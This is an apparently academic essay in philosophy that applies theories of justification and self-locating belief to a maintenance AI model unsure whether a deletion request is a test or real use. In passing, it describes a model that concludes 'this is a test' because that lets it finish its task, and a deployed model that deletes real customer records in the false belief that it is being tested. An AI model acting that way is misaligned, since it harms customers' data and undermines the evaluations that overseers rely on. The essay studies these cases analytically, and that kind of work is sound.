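One option is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the model reports the same credence c in every run, its average score over the pool is

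0.9(1 − c)² + 0.1c² = (c − 0.9)² + 0.09.

The best constant credence is therefore 0.9, with an average score of 0.09. A credence of 1 has an average score of 0.1, and a credence of 0.5 has an average score of 0.25.

Jeff Dunn and Weng Hong Tang, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, object to measuring reliability by average Brier score. Sometimes the evidence calls for a middling credence. If you see a vague outline that might be a horse, a credence of 0.6 that it is one may be exactly right. But a process that produces only middling credences can never get a very good average Brier score. In the runs with the log line, a credence of one half exactly matches the frequency of tests, yet it always scores 0.25.

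Dunn prefers calibration, which is agreement between credences and frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80 percent of the days for which she gives rain a probability of 0.8. A model that always reports 0.9 is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 runs. A reliabilist can therefore hold that its credence is justified, and equally so in a test and in a real run, because the same well-calibrated process produces it in both. An evidentialist could agree if the model had evidence of the base rate. On the calibration view, the model could be justified without such evidence if training had given it a well-calibrated way of producing credences.

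Goldman was sceptical of calibration because someone who happens to be right about 70 percent of her opinions would be perfectly calibrated if she gave each a credence of 0.7, even if she had no good reason to. Dunn replies that we should also examine nearby possibilities, where a lucky match would disappear. Suppose the model always reports 0.9 and the company could easily have staged 500 tests instead of 900. The model would then have been badly calibrated, whereas a model that relied on an accurate register would have adjusted its credence.

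Tang worries instead that a well-calibrated process can be insensitive to evidence. Suppose one model ignores the log line and always reports 0.9, while another reports 0.5 when the line is present and about 0.99 when it is absent. Both are calibrated over the pool, but the second is much more accurate, with an average Brier score of about 0.055 instead of 0.09. Tang requires a justified credence to rest on some ground and to be close to the objective probability that the claim is true given that ground. If the model's ground includes the log line, only a credence near one half meets this requirement. But a model that bases its credence on the request alone could meet it with 0.9. A reliabilist who wants to criticise that model for ignoring the line also needs something like Goldman's condition about available processes.

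Using credences doesn't avoid the generality problem. A constant credence of 0.9 is calibrated over the whole pool, but it is too low for tests alone and far too high for real runs alone. Credences do make the choice of runs matter less, because the belief "this is a test" is false in a real run, while a credence of 0.9 still leaves the model some reason for caution.

### Trained on tests, then deployed

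The demon's victim seems to have justified beliefs even though her perception is unreliable in her environment. Most reliabilist replies depend on where we should measure a process's reliability. The same question arises for a model that moves from training into use.

Suppose developers train a language model for maintenance work on tasks, 99 percent of which are staged and count as tests here. The model learns to conclude "this is a test" whenever it receives a task, and during training it is right 99 percent of the time. After its release, every task is real but the model still draws this conclusion, so it is always wrong.

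Some reliabilists deny that the demon's victim has justified beliefs. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, calls this the "heroic" response, borrowing the term from Sosa. These philosophers reason that justification is supposed to be a good route to truth, and the victim's perception doesn't lead her to the truth. They usually grant that she is rational, and think that people who call her justified confuse justification with rationality. On their view, the deployed model's belief is unjustified, whatever its record in training.

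Kent Bach and Mylan Engel distinguish a justified person from a justified belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the victim is justified in believing as she does because she has reasoned well, but that her belief is not justified because its source is unreliable. Likewise, if the deployed model has reasoned carefully from what it learned in training, it could be justified in believing as it does even though its belief is not justified. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel object that if someone is justified in believing something, then the belief is justified.

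Goldman later distinguished strong justification, which requires a process that is reliable in the believer's environment, from weak justification, which a belief has if its source is unreliable but the believer is blameless. The model's belief would be strongly justified in training and at best weakly justified after release. BonJour objects that this misses the intuition that the demon's victim is just as well justified as we are. One could instead count every blameless belief as weakly justified, so that we and the victim share that status. But a brainwashed person may be blameless too, and as Robert Audi stresses, the victim seems to have more in her favour than blamelessness. A model that training has simply conditioned to say "test" may be more like the brainwashed person than the victim.

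### Measuring reliability somewhere else

Other replies keep the victim's beliefs justified by assessing her perception in more favourable surroundings. In 1979 Goldman considered counting only environments that nobody has arranged to agree or conflict with the thinker's beliefs. That excludes demons, but also tests, which evaluators arrange to look real. The model's habit would then count as unreliable even during training, because only real tasks would count. Graham objects that people constantly rearrange their surroundings, and that we surely don't lose our justification for what we see at night by turning on the lights.

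Goldman next proposed assessing processes in "normal worlds", where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. We believe that perception is a good guide to our surroundings, so the victim's perceptual beliefs are justified on this proposal. Goldman abandoned the idea two years later, partly because it was unclear who "we" are and which of our general beliefs count. For example, the model's habit is unreliable in normal worlds if the relevant belief is that requests from employees come from employees, but reliable there if the relevant belief is the developers' belief that most of the model's tasks are staged.

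Indexical reliabilism, which Sosa and Comesaña defended, assesses beliefs in two ways. A belief is apt-justified if its source is reliable in the world where the thinker forms it, and adroit-justified if its source is reliable in our actual world. The victim's beliefs are adroit-justified but not apt-justified. This distinction doesn't help with the deployed model, because training and deployment both take place in the actual world. We could adapt it by assessing how reliable the model's habit is in the speaker's setting. A trainer could then correctly call the habit justified while a customer correctly called it unjustified. Graham criticises indexical reliabilism for a similar result. We would speak truly if we called the victim's beliefs justified, but she would speak falsely if she did.

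Approved-list reliabilism is a theory of how people decide whether to call a belief justified. According to this theory, they keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and they call the victim's beliefs justified because perception is on the reliable list. They might disagree about the model, since a trainer who has seen thousands of staged tasks and a customer who has seen none may have put its habit on different lists.

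### Whether training is the model's home

Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer propose that to justify a belief, a process must be reliable in the thinker's home world, meaning the environments that help determine what her thoughts are about. For example, someone who grew up where people called a similar-looking metal "gold" would be thinking about that metal when she used the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Comesaña that closely resembles deployment. A woman lives normally until the day after her thirtieth birthday, when a demon begins to deceive her. Her beliefs still seem justified, and home-world reliabilists can agree, because her perception was reliable in the environment that gave her thoughts their content.

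Release could be a similar switch for the model. If training is its home, its belief that it is being tested may remain justified after release, even though it is now always false. But on Majors and Sawyer's definition, staged training is probably not the model's home. The meanings it gives "server" and "customer" presumably come from the human writing it learned from first, which is mostly about real servers and customers. The staged tasks came later and used words that already had those meanings.

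Graham bases a different account of home conditions on the work of Tyler Burge. For Burge, a perceptual system's normal conditions are those in which it acquired its ability to represent things. Graham extends the idea to functions. Hearts exist today partly because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and its normal conditions are those in which past hearts pumped blood. Learning by trial and error can also create functions, so a model's training could presumably create them too.

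Whether the model's habit has the right function depends on why training preserved it. If the developers rewarded the model for correctly saying whether tasks were staged, the habit survived because it produced true beliefs, and training is the setting where it acquired that function. But if they rewarded only finished tasks, and the model finished more of them when it assumed that nothing was at stake, the habit survived because it was useful. It would then lack the function that Graham requires, even in training, where it was right 99 percent of the time. Burge makes a similar point about rabbits, whose perceptions of danger may help them survive even if most are false alarms.

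If the habit does have the function of producing true beliefs, Graham's account gives the deployed model a partial kind of justification. Of the several grades he distinguishes, a belief has the lowest if it comes from a system whose function is to produce true beliefs reliably and that system is working normally, even in abnormal conditions. He compares the victim's perception to a car on a mechanic's lift, which can be in perfect working order although it isn't taking anyone anywhere. The next grade also requires normal conditions, so the deployed model's belief would have the lowest grade but not the next one. Graham doesn't think it is enough that a process would be reliable elsewhere. He points out that the Scottish banknotes in his wallet aren't valuable in New Jersey just because they would buy coffee in Glasgow.

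The developers' intentions suggest another home for the model. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a related theory, proper functionalism, on which a faculty is assessed by whether it leads to truth in the environment it was "designed" for. Developers train a model on staged tasks so that it will work well on real ones. If their purpose determines the relevant environment, the model's home is deployment, where its habit always fails. The conditions that shaped the model therefore differ from those its developers had in mind, and defenders of home-world theories need to say which count.

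### Reliability as a disposition

Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists don't need any of these revisions, because reliability is a disposition and a thing can have a disposition without showing it. A fragile vase remains fragile even if a sorcerer protects it with a spell every time someone strikes it. Similarly, the victim's perception may still be disposed to produce true beliefs even though the demon always prevents it from doing so. Simple reliabilism would then count her beliefs as justified.

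Madison replies that a vase's fragility depends on its internal structure, while the reliability of a process also depends on its surroundings. Baysan says that a reliable process produces mostly true beliefs in the right circumstances. Madison thinks this amounts to assessing the process in a special set of favourable circumstances, which is the kind of revision Baysan hoped to avoid. Madison also imagines a demon that deceives its victims in every possible world they inhabit. Their beliefs still seem justified, but it is hard to see how their perception could be disposed to produce true beliefs if it could never produce any. Finally, if a process can be reliable while always producing falsehoods, it is unclear why we should value reliability.

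Baysan's comparison supports the deployed model less well than it supports the demon's victim. Nobody interferes with the model after its release, so no one plays the part of the sorcerer. Its habit fails on the tasks it now receives. Evaluators do play that part when they test a model that takes requests at face value, because they create the conditions that make its conclusions false. If Baysan is right, a disposition that the evaluators have blocked could justify this model's belief that a test is real use. This defense is much harder to make for a model that believes real use is a test.

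### Barns and imitation barns

A true belief from a generally reliable source can still fall short of knowledge. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) describes Henry, who sees a barn from the road and believes it is a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from where he is. He happens to be looking at a real barn, but he would have made the same judgement about a facade. Goldman thinks that once we learn about the facades, we are strongly inclined to deny that Henry knows it is a barn. His belief still seems justified, because his eyesight is good and he has no reason to suspect anything.

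Suppose the maintenance model has no information about tests and takes every request at face value. It handles the 1,000 deletion requests and 50,000 real requests of other kinds. Taking requests at face value is then right about 98 percent of the time, so a reliabilist who counts all the requests will call the resulting beliefs justified. But the deletion requests are like Henry's district, with nine imitations for every genuine case. When an employee sends a deletion request, the model's belief that it is real is true and plausibly justified, yet it seems not to be knowledge, because the belief would have been false in most runs that look the same.

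Whether the belief is justified again depends on which cases we count. If we assess Henry's eyesight only in that district, it is a poor way to identify barns, and his belief isn't justified either. The same is true of the model's belief if we count only deletion requests. Under Goldman's condition about available processes, Henry also could no longer simply trust his eyes if someone told him about the facades. A model that has read the register is in the same position.

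Philosophers disagree about whether Henry lacks knowledge and, if he does, why. One explanation is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief couldn't easily have been false. But on some accounts, a person knows something if their belief is true because of their competence, and Jennifer Lackey argues that Henry seems to meet this condition. Duncan Pritchard accepts that competence isn't enough and adds a safety requirement. By that standard, the model, like Henry, may not know that it is being tested even when it correctly says so, because one in ten runs that look the same is real.

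### The case for and against reliabilism

Reliabilism's greatest strength here is that it takes the model's actual errors into account. If the model answers "test" in every real run, its way of forming beliefs is flawed, even if its evidence is misleading and every step of its reasoning is sound. Developers can look for such failures by comparing the model's answers with the true status of many runs, without first deciding whether the model is conscious or which of its internal states count as evidence. On the calibration version, the model can also be justified in holding a credence of 0.9 that it is being tested when nine runs in ten are tests, without treating the matter as settled.

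The most serious objection is that, when the inputs are indistinguishable, justification depends on the developers' schedule. Suppose the company adds 9,000 real runs to the original 1,000. The share of correct "test" answers falls from 90 percent to 9 percent, and a constant credence of 0.9 becomes badly calibrated. If nobody tells the model about the change, its evidence and reasoning stay the same, yet its conclusion is no longer justified. Goldman could accept this, because he never claimed that thinkers can always tell whether their beliefs are justified. But he would still have to say which runs determine whether the model's belief is justified on the first real task after the change: the thousand before it, the thousands after it, or all of them. Nothing in the model's process settles that choice. Reliabilism is therefore more convincing as a way to assess a model's habits over a specified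 set of runs than as a way to judge its belief in a single run.

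## The knowledge-first view: excused but not justified

Timothy Williamson holds that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. Philosophers call this position knowledge-first, because it explains justification in terms of knowledge instead of the other way round. Since nobody can know something false, a model that takes a real run for a test has an unjustified belief, and at best an excuse for it, however carefully it reasoned. Evidentialists and most reliabilists, by contrast, accept that a justified belief can be false.

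Heil's *Finding Excuses for J=K* (2022) illustrates the view with two museum visitors. After a warning about a robbery, the museum has replaced a piece of Victorian jewellery with an indistinguishable fake. Mary looks at the fake and believes that it is Victorian. Mark visits a few days later, when the original is back in its case, and forms the same belief in the same way. Only Mark knows that the piece he sees is Victorian, so on this view only his belief is justified.

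### Evidence that only one thinker has

Williamson's *Knowledge and Belief* answers scepticism partly with the view that a person's evidence is what the person knows. The sceptic compares a good case, in which you have hands and see them, with a bad case, in which you are a handless brain in a vat and a machine produces the same appearances. If your evidence were the same in both cases, it would give you no reason to think the good case more probable. Williamson replies that in the good case you see that you have hands, and this fact is part of your evidence. It is not part of the brain's evidence, because the brain has no hands.

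The brain can't tell that it lacks this evidence. Williamson argues that on any account of evidence, we can't always tell whether we have it, so the worry that this makes evidence useless would apply to every account. Suppose your evidence changes so slowly that you can never know it differs from one moment to the next, yet by the end it is very different. It must have changed at some step, since otherwise it would be the same at the end as at the beginning, and you couldn't have known about the change at that step.

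### Three norms of belief

Williamson connects justification with norms, which are rules about what one ought to do. As Heil explains, a basic norm such as "keep your promises" generates two weaker ones. You should be the kind of person who tends to keep promises, and you should do what such a person would do in your situation. An unreliable person can meet the last of these by behaving, just this once, as a reliable person would. The corresponding norms for belief are:

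1. The knowledge norm: believe something only if you know it.
2. The character norm: be disposed to believe only what you know.
3. The conduct norm: believe what someone with that disposition would believe in your situation.

A belief is justified only by meeting the knowledge norm. Mary breaks this norm, but she meets the conduct norm, because someone who tends to believe only what they know would trust their eyes in a museum when nothing seemed wrong. Williamson thinks this excuses her. The demon's victim has the same excuse for her beliefs.

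The conduct norm doesn't require superhuman powers, so Mary doesn't have to detect a perfect fake. Williamson observes in *Ambiguous Rationality* that when we ask what a good person would do, we imagine someone better than the average human but short of a perfectly good god.

A model with no information about tests could be in Mary's position. Suppose an evaluator sends the deletion request and the model believes that an employee sent it. The belief is false, so it breaks the knowledge norm. But the model has an excuse if someone disposed to believe only what they know would have believed the same thing.

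### Excuses and exemptions

Many philosophers think "excused" is too weak a description of the demon's victim. A brainwashed person is blameless too, but the victim has more in her favour, so they conclude that she is justified.

Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, replies that this comparison overlooks a third category. A justification shows that someone had sufficient reason for what they did. An excuse applies when they lacked sufficient reason but are not to blame, even though their rational capacities were intact. An exemption applies when they lacked those capacities or something had impaired them, as in cases of brainwashing, infancy or insanity.

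Excuses, by contrast, require good use of one's capacities. A slip excuses someone who took reasonable care, but not someone who could see the slip coming and went ahead anyway. If the victim has an excuse, we should therefore expect her to reason well, so her excellent reasoning doesn't show that her belief is justified. The same is true of a model that reasons well from a misleading log.

### Whether the tested copy knows

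Suppose two copies of the maintenance model receive the deletion request, one in a test and one in a real run, and both conclude outright that they are being tested. The deployed copy's belief is false, so it isn't knowledge. The tested copy's belief is true, and it may seem to be in Mark's position. But the safety requirement that Pritchard places on knowledge suggests that it doesn't know either:

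1. A belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the believer could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way.
2. The tested copy could easily have been in a real run, because 100 of the 1,000 runs that open with this request are real.
3. In a real run it would have reached the same conclusion in the same way, and it would have been wrong.
4. The tested copy therefore doesn't know that it is being tested.
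5. If only knowledge is justified, its outright belief is unjustified.

The result is the same if both copies conclude that the run is real. The deployed copy is then right, but the same conclusion would be wrong in 900 of the 1,000 runs. Neither copy is justified in believing either answer outright.

The wording of the first premise matters because the argument about the copies needs a safety condition that counts errors the believer could easily have made in the same way about other cases. If the company fixed its schedule weeks ago, the 412th run was always going to be a test, so the belief that this particular run is a test could not easily have been false. Likewise, the barn that Henry sees among the facades was never going to be a facade, but he could easily have looked at a different building and formed a false belief about it in the same way. Anyone who thinks Henry does know that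 he sees a barn will probably reject a safety condition that counts such errors.

It is also unclear how easily an error must be able to occur to rule out knowledge. Heil says that Mark knows the jewellery is Victorian, although he would have been looking at a fake a few days earlier. Under a strict safety condition, he might not know this. The copies are a clearer case, because the tests and the real runs are on the same schedule, and a tenth of the runs are real.

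A formal model of knowledge shows why Williamson needs something like safety here. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, describe models in which someone knows a claim if it is true in every situation "accessible" from their own, meaning every situation they could be in for all they know. In the logic called S5, accessibility is symmetric, so if someone in situation A could be in B for all they know, then someone in B could be in A for all they know. The deployed copy could be in a test for all it knows, so in S5 the tested copy could be deployed for all it knows, and would therefore not know it is being tested.

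Williamson uses a weaker logic, T, which requires only that every situation be accessible from itself. His answer to the sceptic depends on accessibility sometimes running one way. For all the brain in a vat knows, it could be in the good case, but you know you are not a brain in a vat. He therefore needs another reason to deny that the tested copy has knowledge while allowing you to know you have hands. Safety provides one, because being a brain in a vat is a remote possibility for you and being in a real run is a close one for the copy.

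The argument also makes justification depend on the developers' plans. If the developers had not yet released the model and could not easily have done so, every run would be a test, and the belief "this is a test" might be safe, in which case the model could know it was being tested. After release, the same belief in response to the same request would no longer be knowledge, even if the model had no information about the change. Reliabilism has a similar consequence. The knowledge-first view is more definite about which runs matter (those that could easily have been this one), but "easily" is vague.

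A copy can still have a high credence that it is being tested. If the model knows that 900 of the 1,000 runs are tests, that fact is part of its evidence, and the knowledge norm as stated applies only to outright belief.

A copy that does believe outright that it is being tested may not even have an excuse. Littlejohn argues in *A justification for excuses* that once we recognise that we are not in a position to know something, it is unreasonable to keep believing it. A model that has read the register can work out that one in ten runs like this is real and that nothing in the request shows whether this is one of them. Someone disposed to believe only what they know would stop at a high credence that this is a test. The informed model therefore breaks the conduct norm as well as the knowledge norm, whereas a model with no information about tests that takes a request at face value may break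 only the knowledge norm.

### Reckless beliefs

Williamson's account of excuses has a difficulty of its own, which Heil illustrates with an example from Jessica Brown. Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport, and both arrive too late. Anna often drives the route, has never known it to take more than an hour, and allows an hour and a half, but an unpredictable pile-up blocks the roads for hours. Bertrand rarely drives there and doesn't try to find out how long it takes. He is enjoying an office party and decides, by wishful thinking, that half an hour will be enough.

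Anna has an excuse for her false belief, and Bertrand seems to have none. But if Bertrand generally believes only what he knows, and the party was a lapse, then he has the disposition that the character norm requires. Since he has this disposition, whatever he does is something that a person with it would do. He therefore meets the conduct norm, and Williamson's account excuses him. Williamson noticed that people with a good general disposition can have a "blip" and do almost anything.

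Heil's repair replaces the general disposition with more specific ones. People gain knowledge in many ways, such as looking, deducing or generalising from long experience. A person has an excuse only if they formed the belief in one of these ways and did what someone disposed to gain knowledge in that way would do. Anna still has an excuse because she generalised from many journeys. Bertrand has none because he relied on wishful thinking, which is not a way of gaining knowledge.

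To show that specific dispositions are the ones that matter, Heil imagines a mathematician who is excellent at proofs but short-sighted, gullible and prone to mishearing. When a colleague interrupts him during a proof, he mixes up two variables without noticing and comes to believe something false. He is not generally disposed to believe only what he knows, but he still seems to have an excuse, because his poor eyesight has nothing to do with his mathematics.

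The repair is useful for judging models, whose abilities are often uneven. A model that usually reasons well may still conclude "this is a test" because that conclusion lets it finish its task. On Williamson's original account, the model's good general record could excuse this belief, but on Heil's account the belief is not excused, because the model did not form it in a way that yields knowledge.

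But Heil also has to explain which ways of forming beliefs count. He suggests those that yield knowledge in normal conditions, so he faces the same problem as the home-world reliabilists, that of deciding which conditions are normal for a model. The related theory in *Knowledge-First Epistemology* derives the norms of belief from a function of generating knowledge, so it raises the same questions about a model's training as Graham's account.

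### Whether the deceived thinker breaks a norm

Madison, in *On Justifications and Excuses*, accepts Williamson's distinction for the sake of argument and asks why we should think the demon's victim needs an excuse at all. He illustrates the distinction with an anarchist who paints a fake crosswalk on a road. Someone who crosses there has broken the law against jaywalking but has a very good excuse. We can look up the law on jaywalking, but there is no statute for belief, so we need another way to find out what its norms are.

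Madison proposes looking at which beliefs we criticise and which we praise. There seems to be nothing to criticise in the victim's belief that she has hands, and we would criticise her if she doubted it without reason. It is bad for a belief to be false, but something can be bad without breaking a norm, so the falsity of her belief doesn't show that she has broken one.

Littlejohn would use Bach and Engel's distinction between a justified person and a justified belief to reply that you and the victim are equally justified as believers, but only your belief is justified. This weakens Madison's method, because our approval of the victim doesn't show whether her belief met the norm. But it doesn't establish that knowledge is the norm, so Littlejohn needs a further argument for that.

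Cohen and Comesaña object that the view makes a famous discovery in epistemology look like a mistake. Edmund Gettier used examples like the broken clock to show that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. If only knowledge is justified, no belief can be an example of this, and the person who reads the right time from a broken clock has a true belief that is excusable but not justified.

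Cohen and Comesaña also argue that we can't explain the excuse without a weaker kind of justification. Williamson had earlier suggested that deceived thinkers have an excuse because they mistakenly think they know. Cohen and Comesaña compare two surgeons who each give a patient a lethal drug, thinking it is the right one. One relied on a label that a resentful technician had switched, and the other carelessly assumed that the nearest bottle was correct. Only the first has an excuse, because only his mistake was rational. They argue that someone deceived by a broken clock likewise has an excuse because it was rational to think that they knew the time. If so, their belief had a genuine kind of justification, which Cohen and Comesaña call rational justification.

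Littlejohn agrees that this sort of excuse requires rationality, but he denies that rationality is enough for justification. Both sides accept that a false belief can be rational. To argue that such a belief can also be justified, Cohen and Comesaña treat belief as an attempt to know. In their example, two people shoot at a terrorist who is about to blow up a school, and the one who misses is just as justified in shooting as the one who hits him. A knowledge-first philosopher could answer that both of them aimed at a real terrorist. The demon's victim is more like someone who shoots an innocent person who looks like a terrorist, and that shooting is much less clearly justified.

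Even if the victim breaks a norm, merely excusing her may seem to give her too little credit, since she did everything right from her own point of view. Boult (2017), in *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, considers this objection and proposes that having an epistemic excuse consists in exercising certain cognitive abilities. On this view, excusing the victim also credits her with exercising those abilities.

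Boult also wants to avoid Gerken's older objection that philosophers invoke excuses just to protect the knowledge norm. Gerken was criticizing the idea that someone has an excuse if they reasonably believe they have met the norm. A small child who mistakes a realistic fake for an apple is blameless but may be unable to think "I know that this is an apple". The conduct norm avoids this problem because a child can believe what a knower would believe without thinking about knowledge. For the same reason, we could apply the norm to a model without first deciding whether it can think about its own knowledge.

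In *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Ballarini questions the idea of blameless belief. Defenders of the knowledge norm treat this idea as familiar from morality, where we distinguish blameless acts from justified ones. Ballarini examines three ways of drawing the moral distinction: by the emotional reactions an act makes appropriate, by the difference between doing wrong and wronging someone, and by how well a person responds to reasons. In each case, she finds it hard to see how a counterpart for belief could explain away the intuition that the victim's beliefs are justified.

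This objection threatens the knowledge-first explanation of that intuition more than the knowledge norm itself. Whether a belief meets a norm is separate from whether anyone may blame the believer. If Ballarini is right, Williamson and Littlejohn need a better account of why the victim seems justified, but an independent argument for the norm could still succeed.

### What depends on the choice of word

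Both sides can agree that a deceived thinker has reasoned well, believes something false and deserves no blame, so their dispute about whether the belief is justified can look merely verbal. Littlejohn grants that "justified" may have a more subjective sense, and says that critics who use it that way don't disagree with him. In *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, Littlejohn (2018) also notes that philosophers generally regard objective norms of belief as harmless but an objective account of justification as hopeless. He finds it puzzling to accept a norm against believing what we don't know while insisting that beliefs that break it are justified.

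Littlejohn's main argument that the issue is substantive compares two uses of force. Agnes uses force against an attacker. A man with the same information and in the same state of mind uses force against someone who only appears to be attacking him. Bystanders who intervene should help Agnes but stop the man, because the person he is fighting is innocent and still has a right not to be attacked. The man's use of force is therefore unjustified, although he may have an excellent excuse. Littlejohn then relies on the principle that a justified belief justifies the actions it makes reasonable. It follows that the man's belief that he needed to use force was unjustified too.

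The maintenance model's mistake has the same structure. Suppose the model deletes real records because it falsely believes it is being tested. An engineer who sees that the server is live should stop the model, and the company may owe its customers compensation. If the model's belief were justified and made deletion reasonable, Littlejohn's principle would imply that the deletion was justified, and it would be hard to explain why the engineer should interfere.

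The disagreement is therefore largely about the principle linking belief to action. According to Littlejohn, Cohen holds that facts beyond a person's evidence can determine what the person ought to do but not what they ought to believe. On that view, the model could be justified in believing that the records are invented without being justified in deleting them. Littlejohn objects that this separates what we should believe from what we should do. But there are other reasons to doubt the principle, since even strong evidence of a test may not justify deleting the records if a mistake would destroy customers' data and waiting would do almost no harm.

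The argument from action also applies only to false beliefs. When the tested copy deletes invented records, nobody has a reason to stop it and nobody deserves compensation. The case of Agnes therefore does not support the claim that the tested copy's true belief is unjustified. That claim depends on the safety condition and on the knowledge norm, which Littlejohn defends partly on the grounds that it explains our judgements about lotteries. Many people hesitate to say that they know their ticket will lose, however good the odds, and the tested copy too has only odds to rely on.

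## How confident an agent may be when only base rates are left

The deletion request gives the maintenance model no clue to its situation, so the model has only the base rate to go on, and whether it may use that rate as its own prior odds is still an open question. The register describes 1,000 runs, but the model needs a probability for only one of them, its own. A belief about which of several situations one is in is called a self-locating belief, and philosophers disagree about whether proportions alone can determine how confident one should be in such a belief.

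### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him that it has built a replica of his base and put a duplicate of him inside, with exactly the same experiences as his. It will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

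Elga's general indifference principle is that an agent should give equal credence to similar centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, so it represents a completely specific situation that someone could be in. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals can't tell their situations apart.

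The restriction to a single possible world is essential. Without it, you would have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat, which Elga calls absurd. A lone deluded brain belongs to a different possible world, and he thinks we may give that world very little credence even if our evidence doesn't rule it out. That reason for low credence no longer applies once we know that the duplicates exist. In a story Elga takes from Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusting brains in vats sees from a label that the program supplying their experiences simulates a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one of them. A model that has read the register is in the same position, because it knows that the tests exist.

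Elga's argument for the principle involves a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al overnight, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 0.1.
2. It should still be 0.1 on the supposition that he is Al.
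3. It should still be 0.1 on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1*a*, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim then gives

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is *a* = 0.5.

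To support the third claim, the controversial one, Elga changes the story so that Al wakes if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that the supposition in the third claim is true, but Elga thinks this person has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 0.1. If the person who wakes could trust his memories of being Al, he should conclude that the coin landed heads. Al could then predict the night before that whoever woke up ought to be confident of heads, even though heads was unlikely.

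### From equal credence to 0.9

If all 1,000 runs open in the same way, their opening moments are 1,000 similar centred worlds. By Elga's principle, each should get the same credence, and the credences must add up to 1, so each gets 0.001. Since 900 of the runs are tests, the model's credence that it is being tested should be 0.9. Elga describes similarity in terms of what experiences feel like. For a model that may have no experiences, a natural substitute is to require the same weights and the same input.

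In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) applies a related principle. If a fraction *x* of all observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and we have no information suggesting that experiences like ours are more or less likely than others to be simulated, then our credence that we are simulated should be *x*. Bostrom compares this to a DNA sequence that a fraction *x* of people carry and that has no known connection with anything observable. Until your DNA is tested, your credence that you carry the sequence should be *x*, even though no two people are exactly alike.

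Bostrom explicitly limits his principle to people who have no information about which observer they are. It is broader than Elga's in another respect, because the observers need not be identical. This is useful because few requests match word for word. If the deletion requests contained different dates and server names, the model could still adopt a credence of 0.9, provided it knew of no connection between those details and whether a request was a test. But the principle does not tell people to divide their credence evenly whenever they know nothing about two hypotheses, so a model with no idea how many runs are tests can't use it to reach a credence of one half.

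Bostrom also appeals to betting, since a model that always bets on "test" will win most of its bets when most runs are tests. If every run were a test, the model could be certain that its own was. As the share of tests rises towards 100 percent, it seems reasonable for the model's credence that it is being tested to rise too.

### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. Someone watching a roulette wheel faces risk, because they don't know where the ball will land but have good reason to give each slot the same probability. We face uncertainty about whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century, because we have no comparable reason to give it any exact probability. Weatherson thinks Al faces uncertainty about who he is, and that ignorance alone can't justify a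 precise probability.

He proposes representing an uncertain person's opinion by a set of probability functions rather than one. Al's credence that he is Al might then range from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1. His credence that he is the duplicate would cover the same range, so he would treat the two possibilities alike without giving either a credence of one half. Similarly, the model's set could include, for each of the 1,000 runs, a probability function on which the model is almost certainly in that run. The model would then treat every run alike, but its credence in "test" would range from almost 0 to almost 1.

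Weatherson also rejects Elga's reasoning about the coma. He describes Mack, who bets on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first she gives a probability of one sixth to the die having landed two. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed two if and only if horse two won. Her opinion about the die should then become as vague as her opinion about the horse. Similarly, when Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson says Al may have no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but that doesn't give him a reason to keep it the same.

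A calculation supports this criticism. Suppose Al wakes with a credence of 0.9 that he is Al, before taking into account that only one person woke. When he takes that into account, his credence in heads becomes (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is 0.5. It stays at 0.1 only if his initial credence that he was Al was 0.5, which is what Elga set out to prove. The third claim can still seem plausible in its own right, but the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't already find it plausible.

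Weatherson's other objections are weaker in the model's case. One relies on Williamson's view of evidence, on which someone who knows that she has hands has evidence that she is not a handless duplicate. The deployed copy of the model could use this objection only if it knew something incompatible with being tested, and the safety condition suggests that it doesn't. Another objection involves a thousand duplicates in coloured cells. The colours run all the way around from green through red, and each is indistinguishable from the next. Applying Elga's principle to each pair of neighbours would force someone in a green cell to consider it equally likely that she is in a red one. Weatherson himself suggests counting two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. Runs with identical inputs meet this stricter condition.

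He also shows that if there are infinitely many duplicates, the principle requires each one to give a credence of 0 to having any particular serial number, while being certain of having one. This breaks a standard axiom of probability theory, although the mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected that axiom. A schedule of 1,000 runs avoids the problem because it is finite.

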